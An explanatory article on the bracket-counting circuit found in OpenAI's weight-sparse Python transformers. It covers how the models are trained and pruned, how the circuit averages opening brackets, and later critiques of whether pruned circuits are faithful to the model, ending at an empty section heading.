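# The bracket nesting-depth circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

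## Training a sparse model and cutting out a circuit

The bracket nesting-depth circuit is a small group of components inside a language model that OpenAI trained on Python code. When a list ends, the circuit determines whether the model predicts one closing bracket, `]`, or two, `]]`. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* as one of three circuits they had worked out by hand. The paper later appeared as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

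The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into the algorithm it carries out. Training produces that algorithm by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts well, and no one can read the resulting connections directly. Most researchers in the field try to analyse a network that has already been trained. Gao and colleagues instead changed the training, forcing most of the weights to zero so that there were fewer connections to analyse, and then searched for the few components that a particular behaviour needs.

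### What a transformer computes, and why it is hard to read

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (such as words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and, at each position, gives a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector called the residual stream at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token during training. Every layer reads from the vector and adds something to it. Each coordinate of the vector is called a channel. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one score, or logit, per possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

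A layer has two parts. The first, attention, is the only place where information passes from one token position to another. It consists of many heads that work side by side. From the residual stream at each position a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. To produce its output at a given position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query q with the key k of every position so far, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. Leaving aside a constant scaling factor, the weight on position j is

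exp(q·kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ)

If all the dot products are equal, every earlier token gets the same weight and the head computes a plain average over the text. Some of OpenAI's models, the bracket model among them, also have an attention sink, a learned number s for each head that enters the denominator:

exp(q·kⱼ) / (exp(s) + Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ))

When s far exceeds the dot products, the sink takes almost all the weight and the head outputs close to zero. Both this case and the plain average occur in the bracket circuit.

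The other part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the channels, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and adds the result back to the channels through a second set of weights.

In an ordinary, dense model, almost all of these weights are nonzero, so a neuron in a model with 2,048 channels reads from and writes to all of them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, adds that most neurons in dense networks seem to perform many distinct functions. One hypothesis is that this results from superposition, in which a dense model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Gao and colleagues write that, on this view, a dense model approximates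 a much larger, untangled sparse network. If the hypothesis is right, a single weight in a dense model has no meaning of its own, because it serves several overlapping patterns at once. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, cite superposition as the reason dense models are difficult to explain weight by weight.

A common way around the problem is to learn new coordinates in which the network's activations look sparse, and to trace circuits in those coordinates. Gao and colleagues object that the resulting circuits may partly reflect the researcher's choice of coordinates. Weight sparsity is instead imposed during training. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over hundreds of channels, so a researcher can study the network's own neurons and weights directly.

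### Forcing the weights to zero

The researchers start with a decoder-only transformer much like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most experiments use 8 layers, 2,048 channels, attention heads of 16 channels each and a context of 256 tokens. The researchers changed settings during the project and warn that their description does not fit every model exactly.

Each training step starts with a standard update. The model predicts the next token throughout a batch of code, and the AdamW optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The procedure then keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. The constraint also applies to the biases and token embeddings.

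A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the gradients and the optimiser's running averages stay dense. The weight still receives an update at the next step, and it stays in the network if that update makes it one of the largest entries. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are. As an exception to the ranking, the procedure leaves every neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights, to reduce the number of dead neurons. Gao and colleagues found that this exception makes the loss worse, and they are not sure they would keep it in future.

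The model starts fully dense, and its number of nonzero weights (L0) falls linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models. As L0 falls, the learning rate (the size of each update) is scaled up in proportion to 1/√L0, on top of the usual warm-up and decay. Without this correction, lowering L0 gradually brought no benefit. The team also found a bug that made the embeddings, the unembedding and the biases go from dense to sparse within a few steps in mid-training. Fixing it made the models very slightly worse, so they kept the bug.

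Sparsity varies between models. The sparsest keep about 1 weight in 1,000, but the paper doesn't give the L0 of the model that contains the bracket circuit, so we can't assume that figure applies to it. More importantly for the method, L0 is set separately from model size. Gao and colleagues can double the number of channels without adding any nonzero weights, which spreads the same number of connections over more neurons and channels, leaving fewer for each.

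The models are also sparse in their activations, the values that neurons and channels take for a particular piece of text. Wherever the researchers later look for circuit components, the network keeps roughly the largest quarter of the values by absolute size and sets the rest to zero. This constraint is much milder than the one on weights. Increasing activation sparsity improves the trade-off between capability and small circuits up to a point, then worsens it.

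Two smaller changes to the GPT-2 design affect how to read a circuit. The normalisation before each attention or MLP block rescales the residual stream but does not subtract its mean, so a channel at zero stays at zero. The models also contain one deliberately dense component, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which adjusts the final logits according to the most recent token alone. The table stores how often one token follows another, which is easy to understand and would otherwise use up scarce weights. It cannot help distinguish a flat list from a nested one when both end in the same number, so the model has to use the earlier text to do that.

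Gao and colleagues trained the models on synthetic Python code generated with OpenAI's GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. One part of the data, with 10 billion tokens, contains especially simple and repetitive idioms. The other, with 25 billion tokens, is meant to be closer to the full range of Python code. They took the idea of including simple material from earlier work on small models that learn from very simple stories, and hoped it would make recognisable circuits form at a smaller scale. They did not test whether the mixture had this effect. The vocabulary is small, with 2,048 tokens. OpenAI released the models but not the data, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a public collection of Python code when they examined one of the sparse models.

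### The bracket model and its task

OpenAI released the model with the bracket circuit as csp_yolo2. The model card, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, links it to the bracket results, and the README of the code repository, OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, gives its size as 475 million parameters, including zeros. That is consistent with the 475.1 million model size in the paper's scaling experiments, although the page that hosts the weights lists 0.4 billion. The paper's most detailed diagram, of a circuit that matches quotation marks, comes from an older model, csp_yolo1, which has 118 million parameters and no attention sinks, so facts about it may not apply to csp_yolo2.

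Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks so that they would have behaviours worth explaining. In each task, the model must choose between two next tokens in a piece of Python. In one, it decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, in another whether a line that begins with `for` or `while` continues with `in` or with a colon, and in a third whether a variable holds a set or a string. The examples come in pairs, one for each answer. In the quotation-mark task, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the mark that opened the string, so the model can't infer the answer from anything else in the text.

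The bracket task, `bracket_counting`, asks for `]` or `]]` according to how many layers of brackets are open. The paper's diagram of the circuit shows the beginning of a nested list:

```
values = [[5, 3
```

It also contains a flat list, here without the comment line that the researchers placed above it in order to fool the model:

```
values = [5, 3, 11, 3, 12
```

When the whole list should end, the correct continuation is `]]` if the list is nested and `]` if it is flat. A single bracket can also be correct in a nested list when it closes one row before another, as in `[[5, 3], [11, 12]]`. The vocabulary mostly removes this ambiguity because it has a separate token, `],`, for a closing bracket followed by a comma, so a bare `]` is unlikely to mark the end of a row with more rows to come.

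### Pruning as a search

A sparse model still has too many parts to inspect one by one, and most of them have nothing to do with brackets. Pruning is the search for the smallest set of nodes that performs the task when all other nodes are off. A node is a single MLP neuron; a query, key or value channel in an attention head; a read from a residual channel at the start of an attention or MLP block; or a write to a residual channel at the end of one.

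*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), a later study with weight-sparse models, describes an 8-layer transformer of width 2,048, with 8,192 MLP neurons and 128 attention heads of 16 channels each in every layer. At those dimensions, each layer has 22,528 nodes (8,192 neurons, 6,144 attention channels, 4,096 reads and 4,096 writes). The whole model has about 180,000 nodes, which makes it impossible to try every subset.

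Gao and colleagues therefore use gradient descent to choose which nodes to keep. They hold the model's weights fixed and give each node i one adjustable number, τᵢ, between −1 and 1. If τᵢ is positive, the node is on and takes its normal value; if τᵢ is negative, the node is off and its value is frozen at its average over the pretraining data, which is called mean ablation. A mean-ablated node carries no information about the current prompt, but it still supplies the constant that the rest of the network normally receives from it. Setting the node to zero would remove that constant too, which might disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the task. Each node is either on for all prompts and token positions or off for all of them.

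The search adjusts the numbers τ so as to minimise

task loss + c × k

where the task loss is the cross-entropy on the chosen task, k is the number of nodes that are on, and c is the price of a node. The price at which the tuning begins is 0.0001, so a node that lowers the task loss by less than that is not worth its place. In the initial settings the values of τ also cluster tightly around 0.1, which means that the search begins with practically the whole model switched on and removes nodes from there.

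The switch is a step function of τ, equal to 0 when τ is negative and 1 when it is positive. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move τ. The team used the standard remedy, a surrogate gradient. The forward pass uses the true step, but the backward pass, which computes how to change τ, uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. This gradient is biased, but it points in a useful direction. At every loss target, the learned masks gave much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by an estimate of their effect on the task loss.

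Once the masks have settled, the algorithm searches for the number of nodes at which the circuit exactly meets a fixed target loss, normally 0.15. In nats, the unit of the paper's other loss figures, 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent on the correct token. A coin toss between the two answers would give 50 per cent and a loss of 0.69. The team could also reach lower losses with larger circuits.

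Cutting away most of a model also tends to leave its probabilities badly calibrated, so a further short optimisation rescales and shifts the pruned model's final logits. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. The adjustment gives the circuit a little help that it did not have inside the original model, so a handful of nodes that "performs the task" does so with that help.

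The search depends heavily on its settings, such as the penalty for each node and the learning rate. An automatic tuner ran 256 pruning jobs for every combination of model and task, in 32 rounds of eight. Results were generally poor in early rounds and far better in late ones. The reported circuit is therefore the smallest found in a long search, and a smaller one may exist. Drori (2026) argues in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that circuits found this way may often fail to show what the intact model does.

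### What the edge count measures

The paper measures a circuit's size by its number of edges, where an edge is a nonzero weight connecting two of the circuit's nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, in which a single neuron reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges. Gao and colleagues score a model overall by the geometric mean of its edge counts across tasks, which keeps one task with a huge circuit from dominating the score.

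A circuit's edge count is a better guide than its node count to how much there is to understand, because it is roughly the number of individual weights a person would have to explain. Suppose a circuit contains ten reads from residual channels and ten neurons in the same layer. In a dense model, nearly all 100 possible connections between them are nonzero, while in a weight-sparse model only a dozen might be. Measured by edges, circuits in the weight-sparse models are about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

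The pruning algorithm, however, penalizes nodes because that is simpler to compute, though the researchers would prefer to prune edges directly. They call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, since a small circuit may still make no sense to a human reader. The algorithm also often leaves in nodes that have a negligible effect on the task loss, and the researchers removed these from the bracket circuit by hand.

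## How the circuit tells a nested list from a flat one

The bracket circuit marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. The model predicts `]]` if the average is above a threshold and `]` if it is below. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that the model handles the task's prompts this way. They spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted, including time for activation patching, which means replacing a node's value with its value on a different prompt and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

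### Marking the brackets and averaging them

In the first step, the embedding of each `[` token puts values into residual channels 759, 826 and 1711, which act as bracket detectors. The circuit doesn't use the final token's embedding, so changing the last number in the list from 3 to 12 doesn't affect it.

In layer 2 (the layers count from 0), attention head 125 adds the three channels together into a single number, its value channel 12. This channel is active at each opening bracket. The head's query is nearly zero, and its keys are constant along the text. Either property would be enough to make the dot products practically equal, so the softmax gives all n tokens the same weight, 1/n. If vⱼ is the detector's value at token j, the head computes

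a = (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ

An attention sink s would change the denominator from n to n + exp(s) when the query is exactly zero. Gao and colleagues give no value of s for head 125, but they describe the head's output as a plain average, so the sink must be small enough to ignore here.

The head writes the average to residual channel 1249 at every token position. The value at each token covers the text up to and including that token, so later layers can use the value at the last token without attending to the brackets again. Gao's team named the channel "list depth" and uses the size of its value to measure how deeply the list is nested.

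Suppose a text is ten tokens long, and each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0 (these numbers are illustrative and do not come from the model). The average is 1/10 = 0.10 for a flat list, which has one opening bracket, and 2/10 = 0.20 for a nested list, which has two. The rest of the circuit has to detect this difference, and in this example a threshold of 0.15 would separate the two lists.

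### Turning the average into a choice

The average in channel 1249 is only somewhat larger for nested lists, but the model has to choose between two tokens. Head 80 in layer 4 turns this difference into a nearly binary signal. It reads channel 1249 into its query channel 4, so a higher average gives a larger query and larger dot products with the keys.

In ordinary attention this would not switch the head on or off. The weights on the tokens always add up to 1, and if all the keys were the same, multiplying the query by any number would leave every weight unchanged. The attention sink makes the difference, because it can absorb the attention that the tokens do not get. Suppose, to keep the algebra simple, that all n tokens have the same key k. The total weight A that falls on tokens, as opposed to the sink, is then

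A = n·exp(q·k) / (exp(s) + n·exp(q·k)) = 1 / (1 + exp(s − ln n − q·k))

This is the logistic curve. A is close to 0 when q·k is well below s − ln n, close to 1 when q·k is well above it, and one half when the two are equal. Gao and colleagues report that q·k is far below the sink for text in flat lists or outside lists, and far above it in nested lists.

If q·k in this example is 100 times the average and s is about 17.3, the midpoint for ten tokens is at q·k = 15, or an average of 0.15. The flat list gives q·k = 10 and A = 0.007. The nested list gives q·k = 20 and A = 0.993, so doubling q·k raises the head's attention to the text almost 150-fold.

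A steep threshold needs large dot products and a correspondingly large sink to offset them when the list is flat. If q·k were only 10 times the average, with the midpoint moved to 1.5 to match, A would be 0.38 for the flat list and 0.62 for the nested one, too close together to work as a switch. A note on the team's diagram of the circuit attributes the softmax's threshold behavior to the very large sink.

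The formula also contains ln n, so with equal keys the threshold changes slightly as the text gets longer. In the example, increasing the length from ten tokens to a hundred would lower the threshold from 0.150 to about 0.127.

When the head is on, it writes a positive value to residual channel 1079, which the researchers call "nested list close", and this raises the score of `]]`. When the head is off, it adds almost nothing, and the model predicts a single bracket. Gao's team does not trace why the single bracket is the default. The cause could be the constants that the switched-off nodes still supply, or the shift that pruning applies to the final logits.

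### Depth or density

The published description includes a detector for `[` and an average of that detector, but nothing that responds to a closing bracket. Channel 1249 therefore seems to hold the density of opening brackets in the text so far, although the name "list depth" suggests the number of brackets still open. If so, a bracket that closed long ago counts as much as one that is still open. This is an inference from the description, and Gao and colleagues do not state it.

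The table shows where the readings come apart, again with illustrative texts of ten tokens and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text so far | Opened | Closed | True depth | Opened ÷ tokens | Depth ÷ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Nested list, in its first row | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Nested list, in its second row | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Flat list after another list has closed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

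A circuit that only counts opening brackets would get the last case wrong, because the earlier list pushes the average over the threshold. But it would have an advantage in long nested lists, where each new row adds an opening bracket and keeps the density of opening brackets up, while depth divided by the number of tokens shrinks. Density may therefore be the more useful signal for typical Python code.

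The diagram supports the inference only weakly. It shows the detector derived from the embedding of `[` alone, with no path from a closing bracket, but the caption calls it a simplified illustration. The embeddings of `]` and `],` could put negative values into the same three channels without the diagram showing it. The team also writes that *unmatched* opening brackets earlier in the text would mislead the circuit, and the word "unmatched" would be unnecessary if matched brackets did the same. Checking the embeddings of the closing tokens in the released weights would settle the question.

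There is firmer evidence that the channel does not hold depth itself. Gao and colleagues plotted its value for lists of increasing length and found that it falls as the list grows, although the nesting stays the same. They describe it as falling in proportion to one over the number of tokens. This rules out a pure count of open brackets but fits the quantities in the last two columns of the table, since both are divided by the length of the text.

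An appendix to the paper mentions a node in the bracket circuit that takes one value for text outside a list, another inside a single list and a third inside a doubly nested list. An average can separate three levels clearly only if the texts are of similar length, because one bracket in five tokens gives the same average, 0.20, as two in ten.

### What the researchers removed by hand

The three steps simplify the circuit that the pruning algorithm returned. Gao and colleagues left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7. To compensate, they rescaled two nodes, the write from layer 2 to channel 1249 and the write from layer 4 to channel 1079.

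Layer 3 also writes to channel 1249. Its head 85 does essentially the same computation as head 125 in layer 2, and another of its heads copies layer 2's result. The two layers' contributions to the channel are highly correlated, both on the bracket prompts and across the pretraining data, so the team suspected that layer 3 only amplifies the signal. The alternative was that the two layers used the channel for partly different information, which the paper calls cross-layer superposition. In that case, removing layer 3 and amplifying layer 2's contribution would hide a real part of the mechanism.

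To test how much of layer 3's write to the channel repeats layer 2's, the researchers replaced it with a linear function of layer 2's write in the unpruned model. The pretraining loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set layer 3's write to zero. The linear function thus preserved a little over four fifths of what layer 3's write contributes, which is good evidence that most of it repeats layer 2.

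The MLP in layer 7, the last layer, reads channel 1079 and helps convert it into the final scores. Removing this MLP makes the circuit worse at the task, but enlarging the signal in channel 1079 compensates. Gao and colleagues consider this equivalent to the scaling and shifting of the logits that their pruning procedure already performs. They again tried a linear replacement, this time for the MLP outputs that survived pruning. It raised the loss by 0.000058 nats per token, while setting those outputs to zero raised it by 0.000269, so nearly four fifths of the effect was linear.

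These losses look tiny, but the tests on layer 3 average over ordinary Python code, where few tokens have anything to do with the end of a list, so the ratios are more informative than the sizes. The linear account misses about a fifth in each case, and the paper does not explore what this remainder does.

The researchers acknowledge that merging several nodes into one rescaled node, which the pruning algorithm cannot do, could make a tangled model look clean if used freely. They judge the redundancy here to be harmless and say they removed layer 3 mostly for simplicity. The simplified circuit describes the signal flow well, but in the intact model two layers feed the depth channel, and an explanation of its exact values would have to include both.

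### How large the circuit is

The paper gives edge counts for the circuit that differ by a factor of several hundred. The diagram's caption lists 7 nodes and 4 edges. The text describes 6 channels with 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, plus 1,217 edges for the omitted parts in layers 3 and 7.

Most of the gap comes from counting different sets of edges. The 4 edges carry the bracket signal between components in the diagram. The 283 edges are all the nonzero weights that connect the six channels to anything else in the model, including weights that aren't involved in closing lists. The 59 omitted channels and neurons have another 1,217 edges, for a total of 1,500.

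The smaller figures do not match each other exactly. Gao and colleagues refer to six channels without listing them, but their description of the three steps includes seven: 759, 826, 1711, 1249, 1079, and one channel each in heads 125 and 80. The steps also imply at least five edges, because three channels feed the value channel of head 125, that value channel feeds channel 1249, and channel 1249 feeds the query of head 80. The simplified diagram, with its "7 nodes and 4 edges", must therefore merge or leave out some connections, so its counts describe the explanation better than the circuit itself.

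The team reports the larger figures because it would like to find circuits by following weights from one understood component to the next, without first choosing a task and pruning for it. That is easy only if each component has few connections. The six bracket channels average about 47 connections each, so someone starting from channel 1249 without bracket prompts would have dozens to check, most of them irrelevant. Gao and colleagues conclude that tracing this circuit without task-specific data would probably be difficult. They are more hopeful about the string-closing circuit, whose four main components have 41 connections in total.

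OpenAI similarly acknowledged in its announcement that circuits for behaviours more complicated than closing a string are harder to explain completely, but said that relatively simple partial explanations can still predict what the model does.

### Two earlier bracket counters

Researchers had already seen uniform averaging used to track brackets, once in a mathematical proof and once in a trained network. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) proved that a two-layer transformer can generate correctly nested brackets of several types, up to a fixed maximum depth D. They did this by specifying such a network.

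The first attention layer of their network sets every query and every key to 1, so that attention is uniform, much as in head 125. The value is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. At position i the head therefore outputs

d / i

where d is the true depth, the number of brackets opened minus the number closed. Yao and colleagues call the denominator "undesirable", because the next layer has to compare depths at different positions and the same depth gives a different number at each. Their network removes it in the first layer's feed-forward block, the counterpart of the MLP. With the help of layer normalisation, this block turns d/i into a point on a circle whose angle is

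θ(d) = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d))

The angle depends only on the depth. The second attention layer then uses it to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which determines the type of bracket that has to close next.

OpenAI's circuit, as published, resembles the first half of this construction. It takes the uniform average but doesn't count closing brackets as −1, and it passes the average to head 80 without undoing the division by length. Normalising the residual stream before layer 4 doesn't cancel that division, because it rescales all the channels by a common factor, while the division affects channel 1249 in particular. The tasks also differ, since the network in the proof must compute the exact depth at every position, while OpenAI's model only needs to tell one level from two, and its training rewards a rule that works on most code.

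The trained network is a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed it in 2022. Unlike a language model, it can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. At each opening parenthesis, a head in the first layer spreads its attention roughly evenly from that point to the end of the string. Opening and closing parentheses push the head's output in almost exactly opposite directions, so the output tracks p, the proportion of opening parentheses in that stretch.

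In a string of only parentheses, this proportion p carries the same information as a count, because the number opened minus the number closed in a stretch of n parentheses is (2p − 1)·n. A balanced string needs p to be exactly one half over the whole string and at most one half over any stretch that runs to the end. The checker's cutoff is therefore at a difference of zero, which stays zero when divided by any length. The bracket circuit has to separate one level from two. After averaging, this means separating 1/n from 2/n even in the simplest case, and both values shrink towards zero as the text grows while the threshold in head 80 barely changes.

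## Whether the circuit is what the model really does

A circuit found by pruning can perform a task without being the mechanism that the whole model uses. Faithfulness is the degree to which the circuit matches that mechanism. Gao and colleagues first tested it with two ablations. The task loss stayed low when they mean-ablated everything outside a circuit, but the model did far worse on the task when they ablated only the circuit's nodes.

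Neither result is specific to brackets. The published curve for keeping only the circuit averages over tasks, and the team reports the deletion result for its circuits in general. When Gao and colleagues write in their announcement that deleting "these few edges" makes the model fail, they are describing the quotation-mark circuit.

Low loss after pruning is weak evidence that a circuit is faithful, because the search optimises for low loss and stops at a circuit that meets the target. The deletion result is more informative, because the search did not optimise the circuits to do damage when removed. Deleting even the smallest circuits severely damaged the model's performance, and deleting larger ones did only slightly more damage. This shows that the model needs these nodes, but not that it uses them in the way the explanation describes.

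### Two ways to fool the model

The best evidence about brackets comes from predicting the model's mistakes. If the model averages an opening-bracket signal over all the text so far, brackets unrelated to the list should raise the average, and a long list should lower it. A model that kept an exact count of open brackets within the list would make neither mistake.

The table extends the earlier illustration, in which the threshold is 0.15.

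| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Flat list below a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list, still in its first row | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` | `]]` |

The threshold drops slightly as the text gets longer, to about 0.146 at 15 tokens and 0.143 at 20, but this changes none of the answers.

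Both predictions were correct. Gao and colleagues got the model to close a flat list twice by putting unmatched opening brackets in a code comment above it. They also got it to close a very long nested list only once, an effect they call context dilution. They state that the unpruned model makes the second mistake. For the first, they refer only to "the model", which in context also seems to mean the whole network. They describe a single comment and give no success rate across many comments.

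These results are stronger evidence than low task loss because the pruning data contained no such inputs. The dilution result is also fairly specific, since the team found that the errors correlate with the size of channel 1249, which holds the average. But list length affects both, so the correlation alone does not prove that the channel causes the errors. A direct test would be to raise channel 1249 in the whole model on a long nested list and check whether the model predicts `]]` again. The researchers do not report this experiment among their activation-patching checks.

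### What the dense models' failure adds

Dense models of similar capability also fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness is not specific to weight-sparse models. Dense models may average brackets too, but other mechanisms would cause the same failure. A head that mostly attends to recent tokens would give the opening brackets less weight as the list grew. A model could also favour `]` without averaging anything, because it had learned that very long Python lists are usually flat.

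Models that behave alike can also differ inside. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu trained a dense and a 75 per cent weight-sparse version of the same transformer to predict steps in formal proofs, then extracted circuits from both. They grouped the connections by layer and component type and compared the ten highest-scoring groups, using examples that both models had solved. The overlap was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.155 for random choices weighted by the same scores. A dense model that fails on long lists may therefore have a quite different bracket circuit.

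Dilution does count against one alternative, in which the model looks up the bracket it has to close. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found this mechanism in small two-layer transformers trained on nested brackets of 20 to 40 types. At a closing bracket, the second layer put about 98 per cent or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Blocking that one connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. Accuracy stayed above 99 per cent on strings of lengths not seen in training. If OpenAI's model worked like this, a long list should affect it less. The comparison is loose, because choosing among 20 or more types of bracket requires finding the matching opening bracket, and OpenAI's task does not.

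In the same experiments, Sharma and colleagues could read the nesting depth from the residual stream with a linear probe, yet removing the directions that the probe used had almost no effect on accuracy. So channel 1249's variation with nesting does not by itself show that the model uses the channel to close lists. The evidence that it does comes from interventions and the two successful attacks.

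### A stricter test

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposes a stricter test than ablation. It swaps values inside the model in ways that should leave the model's behaviour unchanged if the explanation is right. The method can replace a node's value with its value on any other input that the explanation treats as equivalent, or, if the explanation treats the node as irrelevant, with its value on a random input. It works backwards from the output, makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

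The way channel 1249 is described can affect whether the explanation passes the test. If the channel holds the depth of the list, its value on one nested list should be a fair substitute for its value on any other nested list. In the table, however, the value is 0.10 for a nested list of 20 tokens and 0.20 for one of ten tokens. Putting the first value into the run on the shorter list would change the answer from `]]` to `]`, so the explanation "this channel holds depth" would fail on such a pair. The explanation "this channel holds the average of the bracket signal" could pass, because it would allow swaps only between equal averages.

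Gao and colleagues write that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Swapping values that should be equivalent works for some tasks but not for all. The requirement that a circuit still work when irrelevant nodes get random values instead of their averages was also much harder to satisfy in early experiments, even on its own. The team does not break these results down by task, so it is unclear how badly the bracket circuit would fail.

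Few explanations fully pass such a test. Redwood's broad explanation of its parenthesis checker recovered 88 to 93 per cent of the difference in loss between shuffled outputs and the intact model. When the researchers specified more of the mechanism, the figure fell to 72 per cent.

OpenAI's circuits do poorly with equivalent swaps partly because some nodes carry information in how strongly they activate. The team binarized the circuits to test how far simple on/off descriptions would suffice. They gradually replaced every node's value with a step function, which gives one fixed number below a cutoff and another above it, and measured the task loss. The circuits often still worked after this change. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights tended to do better, although the results were noisy.

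The team cites the three-valued node in the bracket circuit as an example of one that doesn't fit two levels. An on/off version of this depth channel could still separate nested lists from flat ones, which is all the task requires, but it would have to give flat lists and ordinary text the same value. A circuit can therefore score well even if it loses part of what a channel represents.

### The defence of mean ablation

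Redwood objects that mean ablation tests a slightly different model from the one under study. Fixing a node at its average can put the network in a state that no real input produces, and can affect performance unpredictably. It also removes variation that the model may rely on.

Gao and colleagues reply that an unnatural state matters only if the circuit depends on nodes that are supposed to be irrelevant. In that case, they argue, the unnatural state should hurt performance much more often than it helps. Unpredictable effects would add noise and probably make circuits look less interpretable. They cite the deletion test as a safeguard against lost variation.

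They also prefer mean ablation to a common alternative, in which each discarded node takes its value from the other prompt in the pair. That method misses anything the two prompts share. In a task about variable types, for example, both prompts use the same variable name, so it would miss the nodes that copy the name to where the model needs it. Circuits scored better under this method, but the researchers found them unsatisfying on inspection.

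The argument that unnatural states usually hurt is convincing for a random set of nodes. But pruning searches a very large number of sets for one with a low loss, so it can find the exceptions where an unnatural state happens to help.

### Drori's replication

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori looked for such exceptions. Drori trained four two-layer models on two billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, and the others kept between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights. The three tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence, and to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

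OpenAI's main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four further findings suggest that being small and looking interpretable isn't enough to show that a circuit is what the model really does.

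Drori first turned the pronoun task into nonsense by making the correct next word "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour that the model did not have.

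Pruning could also change a node's role. One node had positive values on male names in the original model and negative values on female names in the pruned one. Another appeared to recognise questions after pruning, but in the original model its value at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. A person who studied only the pruned model would describe both nodes incorrectly. Gao and colleagues guarded against this in the quotation-mark circuit by examining nodes on ordinary code as well as on the task. Some, but not all, kept exactly the same meaning.

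In a third case, the pruned circuit had lost an attention pattern that the model used. The last finding concerned new inputs in the task with two people, where a sentence might begin "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" and the next word should be "him". All the prompts used for pruning paired a male with a female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model got 89 per cent of the mixed prompts right and 81 per cent of the same-gender ones, so it could not have been relying on the second rule.

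Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points. In 77 runs, the circuit met the loss target of 0.15, which OpenAI also used. Many of these 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the correct word on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the wrong rule. A circuit's loss on the pruning task did not show which rule it followed.

Earlier work found the same kind of gap by other means. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on nested brackets and then compressed the keys and queries of its second layer. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures, but it often disagreed with the original on unfamiliar ones, where the original remained almost perfect. But when the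 researchers instead made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. They also found gaps in models of computer code.

The bracket circuit has a better record on new inputs than many of Drori's circuits, because the whole model makes the two mistakes that the circuit predicts. But Gao and colleagues chose those inputs, and a wider comparison could still find differences between the circuit and the model. The earlier example of a flat list that follows a closed one would be a good test.

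### How far the criticism reaches

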